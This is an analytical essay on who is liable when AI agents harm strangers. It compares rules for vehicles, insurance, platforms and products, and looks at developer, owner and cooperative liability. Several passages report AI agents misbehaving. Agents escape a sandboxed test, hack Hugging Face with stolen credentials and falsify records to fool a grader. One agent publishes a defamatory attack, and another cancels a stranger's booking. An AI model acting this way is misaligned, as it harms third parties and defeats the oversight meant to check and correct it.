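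China may follow Britain. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that the government seems inclined to make the carmaker liable while a Level 3 system is driving. Germany still places liability first on the keeper. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* confirms that the keeper's strict liability also applies to automated cars. A 2017 amendment doubled the liability caps for these cars, to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property. *Reasonable, adequate and efficient allocation of liability costs for automated vehicles* (2018) concludes that the amendment otherwise mostly preserved the existing framework.

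The United States has no federal liability statute for self-driving cars. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm's overview from before July 2026, describes the SELF DRIVE Act, a House bill that would regulate safety but leave liability to the states. Since July, police in California have been able to send the manufacturer or operator a notice when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. Some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 automation because of the liability risk. Michigan, Florida and Nevada limit a manufacturer's liability if another firm modified the car after its sale, according to Mondaq. Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), testimony to a state senate committee, argues that safe operation doesn't require such rules.

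Of these approaches, Germany's seems the easiest to transfer to private agents, because it works even when no company stands behind the system.

### Should an agent's owner pay without fault?

The argument for strict liability is that owners choose to run the agent, benefit from it, and can take care or buy insurance, while victims cannot prove fault.

Strict liability affects how much people run an agent. The owner in the earlier example skips an approval step because it costs $6 a task and prevents only $5 of expected loss. Under negligence law, that owner pays nothing for the losses and has no reason to withhold jobs worth only 50 cents. Under strict liability, the owner would still skip the step but would stop giving the agent jobs worth less than $5. This is an improvement because those jobs cost strangers more than they are worth to the owner. However, it depends on the owner knowing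 roughly what the agent is doing, which is harder when the agent looks for work by itself.

The claim about benefit is only partly true. A model provider collects its subscription fee whether or not the agent causes harm. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had been offering code to free scientific software projects, and if the code had been good, much of the benefit would have gone to people who draw charts in Python. The benefit also has little to do with the size of the damage, since an agent that saves its owner ten minutes a day can delete a small firm's customer records.

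Whether owners can take care is the most contested of the four, because somebody else trained the model. Haykel thinks that the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, is often the developer in the case of AI agents. Developers control the system's design, training data and safety measures, while users typically lack expertise and meaningful control over its behaviour. The owner of an agent that runs on Claude can't retrain the model. The provider may also replace the model behind a subscription, which could change the agent's behaviour even though its owner has changed nothing.

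Still, the owner of a private agent controls much more than someone typing into a chatbot. The owner sets the agent's permissions, which determine how much damage a bad decision can do, even though the model largely determines how often the agent makes one. An agent without a card number cannot overspend, whichever model it uses. Permissions help less when the harmful act is the same kind of act as the useful one. Rathbun had permission to post on its own blog, and it published the attack there. Its owner could have prevented this only by reading posts before they were published or by not letting it publish at all.

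German vehicle keepers do not control how their brakes are made, just as owners of an AI agent may not control how its model is made. When two vehicles collide, section 17 of the Road Traffic Act lets a keeper avoid sharing the loss if the accident was unavoidable, but never if the cause was a defect or malfunction. The keeper's insurer pays and can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. On this reasoning, the victim should still be paid when an owner lacks control over the model, and that lack of control is a good reason to give the owner a claim against the developer.

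That only works if a claim against the developer can succeed and be paid. A carmaker has factories and a reputation to protect, but OpenClaw's foundation gives its software away, and open-weight models commonly come with a licence that disclaims liability. If the claim fails, a strictly liable owner has to pay for harm caused by the developer's mistakes, which could ruin a hobbyist.

Victims struggle to prove fault because the owner often holds the evidence and can delete it, as Rathbun's owner did. Haykel suggests presuming the developer liable when an agent departs from published good practice, unless the developer can prove otherwise. A legislature could apply a similar presumption to owners, as German law already does to drivers. An owner could rebut it by showing the court that they had kept the logs and required approval for risky actions, which an owner who had wiped the server could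 not do. Reversing the burden of proof would solve most of the evidence problem without making careful owners pay, so the difficulty of proving fault is a weaker argument for strict liability than it seems.

Deciding what counts as harm is a less familiar difficulty, because harm is usually obvious after a car crash. If Andrew's agent had simply booked the last place in a class a second before somebody else tried to, that person would still have lost the place, but nobody would expect Andrew to pay. Agents often compete with people for tickets, bargains and appointments, so a rule that made owners pay for every loss would be absurd.

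German vehicle keepers are strictly liable only for death, injury and property damage, which would exclude most of what agents do wrong. A strict liability rule for agents would need its own list of harms, probably including physical damage, deletion of other people's data and unauthorised payments from their accounts. For everything else, a combination of New York's and Tennessee's rules seems better, under which the owner would pay if the act would have been wrongful had a person done it with the owner's permission.

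### Owners who cannot pay

Strict liability is supposed to make owners careful by making them pay for any harm, which does not work if they can't pay. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500,000 of harm, and precautions costing $1,000 would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The owner should take the precautions, because they would reduce the expected harm by $4,000, from $5,000 to $1,000.

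Now suppose the owner has only $20,000 that a court could reach. Any harm above that amount costs them nothing more.

| | Owner who can pay in full | Owner with $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bill without precautions | $5,000 | $200 |
| Expected bill with precautions | $1,000 | $40 |
| What the precautions save the owner | $4,000 | $160 |
| What the precautions cost | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The poorer owner doesn't take the precautions, because they would spend $1,000 to save $160. Precautions are worthwhile only for an owner with at least $125,000 to lose, since 0.8 per cent of $125,000 is $1,000.

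Negligence does slightly better here, because an owner who takes the precautions owes nothing if harm still occurs. They avoid the whole 1 per cent risk, so the threshold falls to $100,000. Strict liability therefore compensates more victims in theory but gives owners with between $100,000 and $125,000 less reason to be careful. The poorer owner also runs the agent too much, because they face an expected cost of $200 for an activity expected to cost other people thousands.

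They won't buy insurance voluntarily either. If the example describes one year of use, full cover would cost $5,000 a year before the insurer's expenses, but would protect the owner from an expected loss of only $200. Making insurance compulsory can fix this if the insurer can check whether the owner takes the precautions. The insurer would charge $5,000 without precautions and $1,000 with them, so the owner would spend $1,000 on precautions to save $4,000 in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell careful owners from careless ones, both pay the same premium, and the owner loses even the $160 incentive to take care. Compulsory insurance would then compensate victims but make accidents more likely.

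Insurers could probably check an agent's settings more easily than they can check how somebody drives. The software could report whether approvals are on and which accounts the agent can reach. But an owner could change the settings after buying the policy, and continuous reporting would let the insurer see the owner's private affairs.

### What compulsory motor insurance has achieved

Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry insurance, but the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, estimated that 15.4 per cent of American motorists were uninsured in 2023. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau says around 300,000 uninsured vehicles are on the road on a given day, less than 1 per cent of the country's vehicles. The figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. British police can automatically check number plates against an insurance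 database. AI agents have no number plates, so if private owners were required to insure them, the share left uninsured would probably be at least as high as it is among American motorists.

Compulsory insurance can also be too low to cover the damage. German law requires cover of at least €7.5 million for injuries, €1.22 million for property and €50,000 for purely financial losses, according to the German government's *Insurance against civil liability in respect of the use of motor vehicles*. New York requires $25,000 for an injured person and $10,000 for property. The New York minimum would have paid for about a twentieth of the damage to the house that the man drove through.

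Guarantee funds pay some of the people whom compulsory insurance misses. The MIB compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, and British motor insurers finance it through a levy, so insured motorists ultimately pay. Germany has a similar fund, but when the driver can't be identified, it generally covers damage to the victim's car only if the same accident killed or seriously injured someone. This makes it harder to claim for minor damage by inventing a hit-and-run. A fund for agents would need even stricter limits, since a fraudster could have their own agent delete their own files and blame an untraceable stranger.

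Haykel describes two American funds that might serve as templates. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s without requiring proof of fault. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, then seeks repayment from the polluter. The oil fund is the better template for agents because it leaves the owner with a reason to be careful. But both funds get their money from an identifiable industry. A levy on subscriptions to AI models would be easy to collect, but people who run open-weight models at home wouldn't contribute, even though their agents could still give rise to claims.

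In 2004, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia published the best-known study of whether compulsory insurance makes drivers less careful. They compared traffic deaths across the American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. Because poverty affects both insurance and road safety, they isolated the changes in insurance that the laws had caused. The laws reduced the share of drivers who were uninsured, and for each percentage point by which that share fell, traffic deaths rose by about 2 per cent.

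In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, that would mean about 20 more deaths for every extra 1 per cent of drivers who bought insurance. An effect that large is hard to believe, because if those drivers had previously caused an average share of the deaths, about ten, they would have had to become three times as dangerous. Uninsured drivers may already be riskier than average, which would make the figure more plausible, but states that changed their insurance laws may also have changed in other ways. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since Shavell's model predicts it when insurers can't observe how carefully people drive.

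The effect could be worse for agents. Drivers who stop worrying about lawsuits still have to worry about dying in a crash, but an owner faces no physical danger when their agent wipes a stranger's files.

### What an agent's owner can insure

Most insurance written specifically for AI is for businesses, not for hobbyists who run an agent on a home computer. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for firms whose AI tools make costly mistakes. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in San Francisco audits companies' agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass.

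Ordinary business policies are becoming less reliable for claims involving AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, has offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude claims arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted what it calls an absolute exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, and it is broad enough to apply to almost any use of AI. A freelancer whose agent answers clients should therefore check renewal documents for such exclusions.

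Private owners mostly rely on their household insurance. A standard American homeowner's policy covers the owner's liability for bodily injury and property damage, and usually excludes business activities. It might pay if an agent turned on a heater and started a fire in the flat next door. It probably would not cover Sebastian Heyneman's 24,000 francs, because he owed that money under a contract. Coverage for deleted files is uncertain, because courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. For a blog post like Rathbun's, the owner would normally need an optional extension for defamation. Personal cyber policies mainly cover the owner's own losses, such as the cost of recovering from fraud.

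Germans are somewhat better placed. Most households there have separate private liability insurance, and many policies include some cover for accidental damage to other people's data over the internet. Insurers wrote those clauses with computer viruses in mind, so they may not cover damage by an agent that misunderstands an instruction. German drone law may be a better guide to what is possible. It makes the keeper of a drone strictly liable and requires insurance, which hobbyists can often get within their household policy. A similar extension for agents would be cheap to sell if insurers knew how often private agents do damage, but Haykel identifies the lack of such data as a critical obstacle to setting premiums.

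Even with good data, insurers would still face the problem of flaws shared by many agents. Suppose an insurer covers a million agents, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $5,000 loss in a given year. It should expect about 1,000 claims costing $5 million in total, or $5 an owner. If the losses are independent, as most car crashes are, the number of claims will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so a $6 premium would almost certainly cover them.

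Now suppose all the agents run the same model, and the whole risk comes from one flaw that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of appearing in any year. The expected cost is still $5 million a year, but the insurer would owe nothing in most years and $5 billion in the year the flaw appeared. A premium of $6 would be far too low, because the insurer would need more than 800 years to collect that much and the flaw could appear in the first. Real agents fall between these cases, since owners use different models and give them different permissions. Even so, a flaw in a popular model would cost $500 million if it affected only one agent in ten.

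Insurers already worry about correlated losses from AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* quoted Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used agents, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays for any single event, or by refusing to cover too many agents that run the same model. A limit keeps the insurer solvent at the victims' expense. The German Road Traffic Act likewise reduces every victim's compensation in proportion when the claims from one accident exceed its cap. If $5 billion of claims were reduced this way to fit a limit of $100 million, each victim would receive two cents on the dollar.

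## Gig platforms, model companies and hosts: the liability of firms behind small owners

If an owner has no money and no insurance, the victim will look for someone else who can pay. A private agent usually relies on several firms, such as the model provider, the project that wrote its software and the host. None of them told the agent to do harm, but it could not have run without them. Ride-hailing companies have spent more than a decade in court over a similar position, because they coordinate huge numbers of drivers who own their own cars.

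### An agent with an obvious owner

The problem hardly arises when the firm that built an agent also runs it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the AI escaped from a supposedly isolated test, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, reports that about 700 agents were involved. They were trying to beat a benchmark whose tasks were often impossible, and also tried to tamper with their own records to fool the automated grader.

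On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards. He calls this conduct a public nuisance, a legal wrong against the community, and asks the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and says it has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

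California still has to prove its case, but as Lopez points out, the agents belonged to OpenAI, "so California knew whom to sue". OpenAI can also pay. If 700 hobbyists had each run one of those agents, Bonta would have had to identify 700 people, most of whom would have had little money. The state would probably still have sued OpenAI as the model's supplier, but it would then have had to explain why a supplier should be liable for what its customers did.

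### When a firm should answer for somebody else

*Gatekeepers* (1986), by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, still gives the standard answer to when a firm should be liable for wrongs committed by others. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent a wrong by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by refusing to sign false accounts. Kraakman would hold gatekeepers liable only if penalties on wrongdoers fail to deter serious misconduct and the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in. The gatekeeper must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost and prevent it reliably, which it can't do if the wrongdoer can find another firm that will cooperate.

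Privately owned agents often meet the condition that penalties on the owner are not enough, because a victim may be unable to find the owner or collect from them. It is less certain that gatekeepers can reliably prevent harm, since a malicious owner whom a model provider refuses to serve can run an open-weight model at home. A careless owner would probably stay with the provider, so gatekeeping should work better against carelessness than against malice.

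An example with invented numbers illustrates the cost condition. Suppose a provider serves a million agents in a month, and 100 of them are about to do $10,000 of damage each. A filter that catches 80 of them prevents $800,000 of harm. If it also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the harmless agents, about 10,000 owners each lose a day's work worth perhaps $50, or $500,000 in total, and the filter is still worth having. If it wrongly stops 3 per cent, owners lose $1.5 million, which is more than the harm the filter prevents.

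A provider that had to pay for all the damage would still use the bad filter, because it would save $800,000 in compensation and lose only $150,000 in business, assuming each wrongly stopped owner cost it $5. Customers bear most of the harm from excessive caution, so liability can make a gatekeeper too strict. The usual remedy is to make it liable only if it fails to take reasonable precautions or ignores a specific warning.

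Kraakman also distinguishes bouncers, gatekeepers who keep wrongdoers out, from chaperones, who watch over a continuing relationship. A marketplace for agent add-ons can act as a bouncer, while a model provider is better placed to act as a chaperone because it handles every step of an agent's work.

### What ride-hailing companies owe to strangers

On New Year's Eve 2013 an Uber driver in San Francisco hit and killed Sofia Liu, a six-year-old who was crossing the road with her family. The driver was using his own car and had no passenger. Uber said he had not been providing its service at the time. It later settled with the family, and California passed a law for such cases. From July 2015, the law required $1 million of liability insurance from the moment a driver accepted a ride until the passenger got out, and less while the driver waited for a request. It got most victims paid without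 deciding whether the driver worked for Uber.

The second question has proved much harder. An employer is vicariously liable for its employees' wrongs but usually not for those of an independent contractor, and it owes contractors fewer benefits. This gave ride-hailing companies a strong reason to call their drivers contractors. Under the traditional American test, courts look at who has the right to control how the work is done. They also consider who supplies the equipment, whether the worker is paid by the hour or by the job, and whether the company can dismiss the worker at will.

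In *Dynamex* (2018), California's Supreme Court adopted a stricter test for wage claims. A worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. A company whose business is providing rides would struggle to prove the second condition. The legislature extended the test to most other employment law in 2019. Uber, Lyft and other platforms then spent over $200 million campaigning for Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020. The measure makes a driver an independent contractor, and "not an employee or agent", if the company doesn't set the driver's hours, require them to accept particular jobs, or stop them from working elsewhere. In return, it guarantees drivers minimum earnings. The state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

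Britain's Supreme Court came to a different conclusion in *Uber v Aslam* (2021), holding that drivers were workers with a right to the minimum wage, even though they could also choose their hours. Uber set the fares and wrote the contract, penalised drivers who turned down too many requests, used passengers' ratings to manage how they drove, and kept drivers and passengers from dealing with each other directly.

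The EU has tried to make control easier to prove through its Platform Work Directive, which presumes that someone is an employee when the facts indicate control and direction. The platform then has to prove otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk* reports that EU institutions expect the directive to protect more than 28 million people. The European Commission first proposed five signs of control, any two of which would trigger the presumption, but the final text leaves the signs to national law and practice. "Control" may therefore mean something different in each member state.

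National laws implementing the Platform Work Directive were due by 2 December 2026, but it is not yet clear how many states met the deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Platform Work Directive including regulation of employment status* lists the Directive as implemented on that date, but this seems to reflect the deadline rather than a count of national laws. In May, the German government was still drafting its law, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026).

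These rules mostly determine what platforms owe their workers. They help a pedestrian injured by a driver only indirectly, if a court that treats the driver as an employee for workers' rights is willing to do the same when deciding whether the platform is liable for the injury.

On 5 February 2026, a federal jury in Phoenix ordered Uber to pay $8.5 million to a woman who said one of its drivers had raped her. The jury rejected her claims that Uber had been negligent and that its app had a defective design. It held Uber liable because the driver was its apparent agent, meaning a person whom a company leads others to believe is acting on its behalf. Uber said it would appeal. The trial was a bellwether, a test case chosen from more than 3,000 similar federal lawsuits. The verdict doesn't bind juries in the other cases, but both sides can use the award as a reference in settlement talks.

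Apparent agency appeals to victims because they need not prove employment or carelessness. But it protects only people who relied on a company's name, as the passenger did. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had not relied on a company's name, and neither had the customer who lost a place on a gym's waitlist. Someone who dealt with an agent because it introduced itself as an Anthropic product would also have a weak claim, since the company itself must have created the impression.

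The EU's rules on short-term rentals, in force since 20 May 2026, require much less of platforms such as Airbnb. Where a city or country registers people who let out their homes, the platform has to collect each host's registration number, show it on the listing, and check a random sample against the official records. The authorities can suspend a number and order the platform to take down the listing. The platform has to help make sure the host can be found, but it does not have to pay if a guest floods the flat below.

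Checking a registration number would be a sensible first duty for websites where agents sell services or publish under their own names. The check costs little and gives websites much less reason to turn away harmless agents than full liability would. It would need a public register of agents or owners, which hardly any country has.

### Which firms control a private agent?

A model provider would easily pass Proposition 22's test. It doesn't tell an owner when to run the agent or which tasks to accept, and it usually doesn't stop them from using a rival's model for the next task. It also doesn't set the price of what the agent sells or find the agent's customers, so under the control tests the owner is plainly not the provider's employee.

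But Uber never had as much influence over its drivers' conduct as a model provider has over an agent's. An Uber driver decides when to brake, and the company can only reward or punish them afterwards. A provider trains the model that chooses each step, and can update it at any time. The control tests miss this because they cover only a firm's control over the *person*. Anthropic did not control Andrew, who asked for a gym class, but its training greatly influenced how an agent reportedly running on Claude went about getting him one.

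| Firm | Sets prices or assigns work | Influence on how the agent acts | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing company, for comparison | Often both | Ratings, rules and penalties for drivers | Every trip |
| Model provider | Usually neither | Training, filters and model updates | Every exchange with its own model |
| Agent-software project | Neither | Default settings and permissions | Very little after the download |
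| Skills marketplace | Neither | The add-ons it offers | Each add-on before an agent installs it |
| Host | Neither | Almost none | Payments and network traffic |

An agent-software project such as OpenClaw has influence because it chose the default settings, which let the agent run commands without asking for approval. But it does not supervise anybody and can't see what an installed copy is doing. A court could reasonably ask whether it was careless in choosing those settings, but it would be very odd to treat the project as the employer of people it doesn't know.

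Skills are add-ons that teach an agent to do a task, and OpenClaw runs a marketplace for them called ClawHub. In February 2026 the security firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341, about 12 per cent, were malicious. Nearly all of these came from one campaign, which tricked owners into installing software that stole passwords. OpenClaw soon began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code.

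The marketplace is the best candidate for a duty to keep out harmful skills. It can check a skill once before thousands of agents install it, and scanning costs the marketplace little. Scanning won't catch every harmful skill, because a skill can consist of ordinary English sentences that lead an agent to cause harm. It seems fair to hold a marketplace liable if it skips basic checks or leaves a skill up after a credible warning, but not for every harmful skill that gets through.

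A host rents out computers and normally doesn't know whether a customer is running an agent or storing photos. European law protects a host from liability for what customers store until it knows that the material is illegal, after which it has to act promptly. American law often protects hosts even after they know. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, says that courts may not treat an internet company as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. GitHub was therefore probably not liable for the attack on Shambaugh, even after he complained.

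The companies whose models wrote the attack could not rely on Section 230 so easily, because they arguably helped create the text. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business and rejected its defence that users know not to trust AI blindly. But Google publishes those summaries on its own site, whereas in Shambaugh's case the owner had set up the blog and let the agent post to it. Schneier argues that the law should treat an agent as acting for whoever deploys it, which here would again be the owner.

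### AI as a defective product

Product liability fits a model provider's influence better than employment law does, because it concerns what a company made rather than whom it supervised. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Even a careful manufacturer has to pay if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and this caused the harm. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect was likely.

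A stranger who has never seen inside a model needs those presumptions, but the Directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for death, injury, recognised psychological illness, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. A neighbour whose family photographs were deleted by an agent might have a claim, but a small company that lost its customer records would not. The gym customer could not claim for losing a place in a class, and Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation.

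Deciding when an agent is defective will also be hard. A brake that fails has plainly not done its job, but Andrew's agent cancelled a stranger's booking in the course of doing its job. A court might decide that people are entitled to expect an agent not to interfere with other people's accounts. The manufacturer would reply that it had told owners to require approval, and that Andrew hadn't.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its preamble says that supply by a non-profit organisation does not, in principle, count as commercial. OpenClaw's foundation would probably escape liability, although a lawyer might ask whether donations from OpenAI, which gains customers when people run agents, change that. A shop that sold small computers with OpenClaw already installed could not use the exclusion, because a company that builds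 free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

Open-weight models are a harder case. A company such as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, gives model files away but also sells access to its models, and courts will have to decide whether the free files are part of that business. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can normally sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative, but a model that a hobbyist downloads from a website may have neither.

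The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so claimants rely on state law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer proceed. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. That is difficult without an agreed standard of care, but Calo thinks negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

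### What Washington might change

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, thinks existing law should come first. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that companies were using human-sounding language about agents to avoid responsibility for what they had caused. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. The FTC is reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR over agents that left their test environments.

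Ferguson's argument is easy to apply to a company that runs its own agents. But when the user is a hobbyist, the "someone" who gives the instruction is the owner, and the argument seems to free the developer from liability. Ferguson took much the same view in 2024, when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer merely because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool, and the FTC later cancelled the order. His position would therefore offer little help to someone harmed by a private agent, especially as the FTC has no obvious interest in pursuing a person who runs one at home.

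On 7 October Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That would help the people whom contracts and apparent agency do not protect. The draft goes further than the AI Agent Accountability Act, the Senate bill on hacking.

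A private agent has at least two developers, so much would depend on which one had to pay. In the gym case, one organisation trained the model that generated the plan to cancel a stranger's place, and another wrote the software that let the agent carry out the plan without approval. Either organisation could blame the other or Andrew.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, addresses this in a model bill for American states. Under the bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, which means a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose a court awards $50,000 and finds the owner 60 per cent responsible and the model's developer 40 per cent, but the owner has only $5,000. If each were liable only for their share, the victim would get $20,000 from the developer and $5,000 from the owner. Under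 joint and several liability, the developer would pay $45,000 and could try to recover $25,000 of it from the owner, but the owner would have no money left to pay it.

This solves the victim's problem at the developer's expense. It is defensible when the developer's product contributed a good deal to the harm, but much less so when the owner switched off every safeguard and the developer was 5 per cent responsible.

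### Terms that send the bill back to the owner

Model providers use contracts to limit what they might owe. The American terms of use that OpenAI introduced in December 2024 capped its liability to a user at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. For a user who paid $20 a month, the limit was $240. If that user's agent did $30,000 of damage to a stranger and the fault lay partly in the model, the user could pay in full and recover less than 1 per cent of it from OpenAI. Terms for businesses often also require the customer to cover claims that outsiders bring against the provider.

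A contract between the provider and the owner can move a loss from one to the other, but it can't take away an outsider's claim against either of them, because the outsider never agreed to it. The contract matters most when the outsider sues the owner first, which is likely because the owner's role is the easiest to explain to a court.

The EU's Directive doesn't let manufacturers contract out of their liability to injured people. Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contract terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the text Congress published. It would also let deployers ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards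 for AI Systems* (2025). This would be a good compromise if it covered private owners who hadn't misused or modified the system, because it would spare them only when the victim could collect from the developer.

Pearson (2026) would protect users more broadly, by shielding people who use AI from negligence claims. He argues that models are too complex and unpredictable for their users to understand. That is a fair description of how a model generates text, but the settings that control whether an agent can spend money or delete files are much easier to understand. An unconditional shield would remove the owner's reason to check those settings, and if the developer couldn't pay damages, the victim would get nothing.

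### Should developers pay, and what would happen to open source?

The case for making developers pay is strongest for large model providers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share. A provider can fix a fault in every agent that uses its model, while an owner can only protect against it in their own agent. The provider can also spread the cost. If private agents did an average of $5 of damage per agent each year, a provider could add $5 to each annual subscription, and no single owner would face ruin. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators liable for what they build.

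The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), another model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would limit strict liability to catastrophes caused by frontier models. Tsalidis argues that no victim or deployer could absorb or insure losses that large. The argument applies less well to a wrongly cancelled gym class, where the losses are small and the owner's instructions explain more of what happened.

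The main objection is that developers would pay for decisions they did not make. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that a model's behaviour depends on both its developer and its user. There are few precedents for dividing responsibility between them. A developer that had to insure every owner's choices would want to restrict those choices. It might refuse to let its model work with OpenClaw and sell only its own agent, with its own limits. Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could push AI companies into their customers' businesses in this way. Private owners would probably be safer, but they would have fewer firms to choose from and less control over their own agents.

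Kahn also warns that this liability could curtail open-source development. A project with a million users and the same average damage of $5 per user would owe $5 million a year, and would have no subscription fees to raise to cover it. It also couldn't monitor its users or switch off a dangerous copy, so it could do little in response except improve the next version or stop publishing. If it stopped, the copies already on people's computers would keep running without security updates, which might well leave strangers worse off.

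Supporters of developer liability can reply that a free product can do as much damage as an expensive one. A company that releases a powerful open-weight model to win customers for its other services is not much like a volunteer who fixes bugs at the weekend. A blanket exemption would let the company pass the risk to others, and would encourage companies to publish products they didn't want to be liable for.

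The EU's distinction between commercial and non-commercial supply seems roughly right, as long as courts look at the whole business and not only at the price of the download. Companies that sold models or finished agents would be liable for defects, while volunteers and non-profit projects would be liable at most for negligence, such as ignoring a serious flaw that someone had reported. A stranger harmed by an agent that a penniless owner had assembled from free software and a free model would still go uncompensated unless there was a fund for such victims.

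## Agents owned in common: cooperatives, partnerships and token-holder groups

A large group of owners usually has more money between them than one hobbyist, but the group's legal form determines how much of it a victim can claim. Members of a registered cooperative or company normally risk only what they put in. If the group is unregistered, the law may treat it as a general partnership, whose partners are personally liable for its debts. A third kind of group, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), issues tokens that carry votes and that holders can sell. It keeps its money in automatic contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) that carry out the result of each vote. Many DAOs never registered as a legal entity, and American courts have had to decide how to classify them.

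### The same accident under two legal forms

Suppose 500 delivery drivers share an agent that finds them jobs and negotiates with warehouses. They keep $200,000 in a common fund. The agent corrupts a warehouse firm's stock records, which costs the firm $5 million, and a court holds the group liable.

If the drivers have registered as a cooperative, a business that its members own and usually control with one vote each, the cooperative owes the debt. The warehouse firm takes the $200,000, which is 4 per cent of its loss. The drivers lose an average of $400 each, and a driver with $6 million in the bank loses no more than the others.

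Limited liability protects members from the cooperative's debts, but not from claims over their own carelessness. If one driver volunteered to set up the agent and gave it far more access than it needed, the warehouse firm could sue that driver for negligence and claim the remaining $4.8 million. That driver may therefore face a much bigger risk than the other 499, who only took the jobs.

If the drivers never registered but split the agent's earnings, they could easily count as a partnership. Most American states define a partnership as two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one. In California, the firm would normally have to use up the common fund first, but could then collect the whole $4.8 million from the driver with $6 million.

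That driver could ask each of the other 499 for their $9,600 share. If only 99 could be found and could pay, they and the wealthy driver would pay $48,000 each. If none could, the wealthy driver would pay the entire bill.

Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991) that each shareholder be liable for a company's torts, but only in proportion to their stake.

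| | Registered cooperative | General partnership | Proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim recovers, if every member can pay a full share | $200,000 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Victim recovers, if only the wealthy member can pay | $200,000 | $5 million | $209,600 |
| Most the wealthy member can lose, beyond a stake in the fund | Nothing, unless personally careless | $4.8 million | $9,600 |

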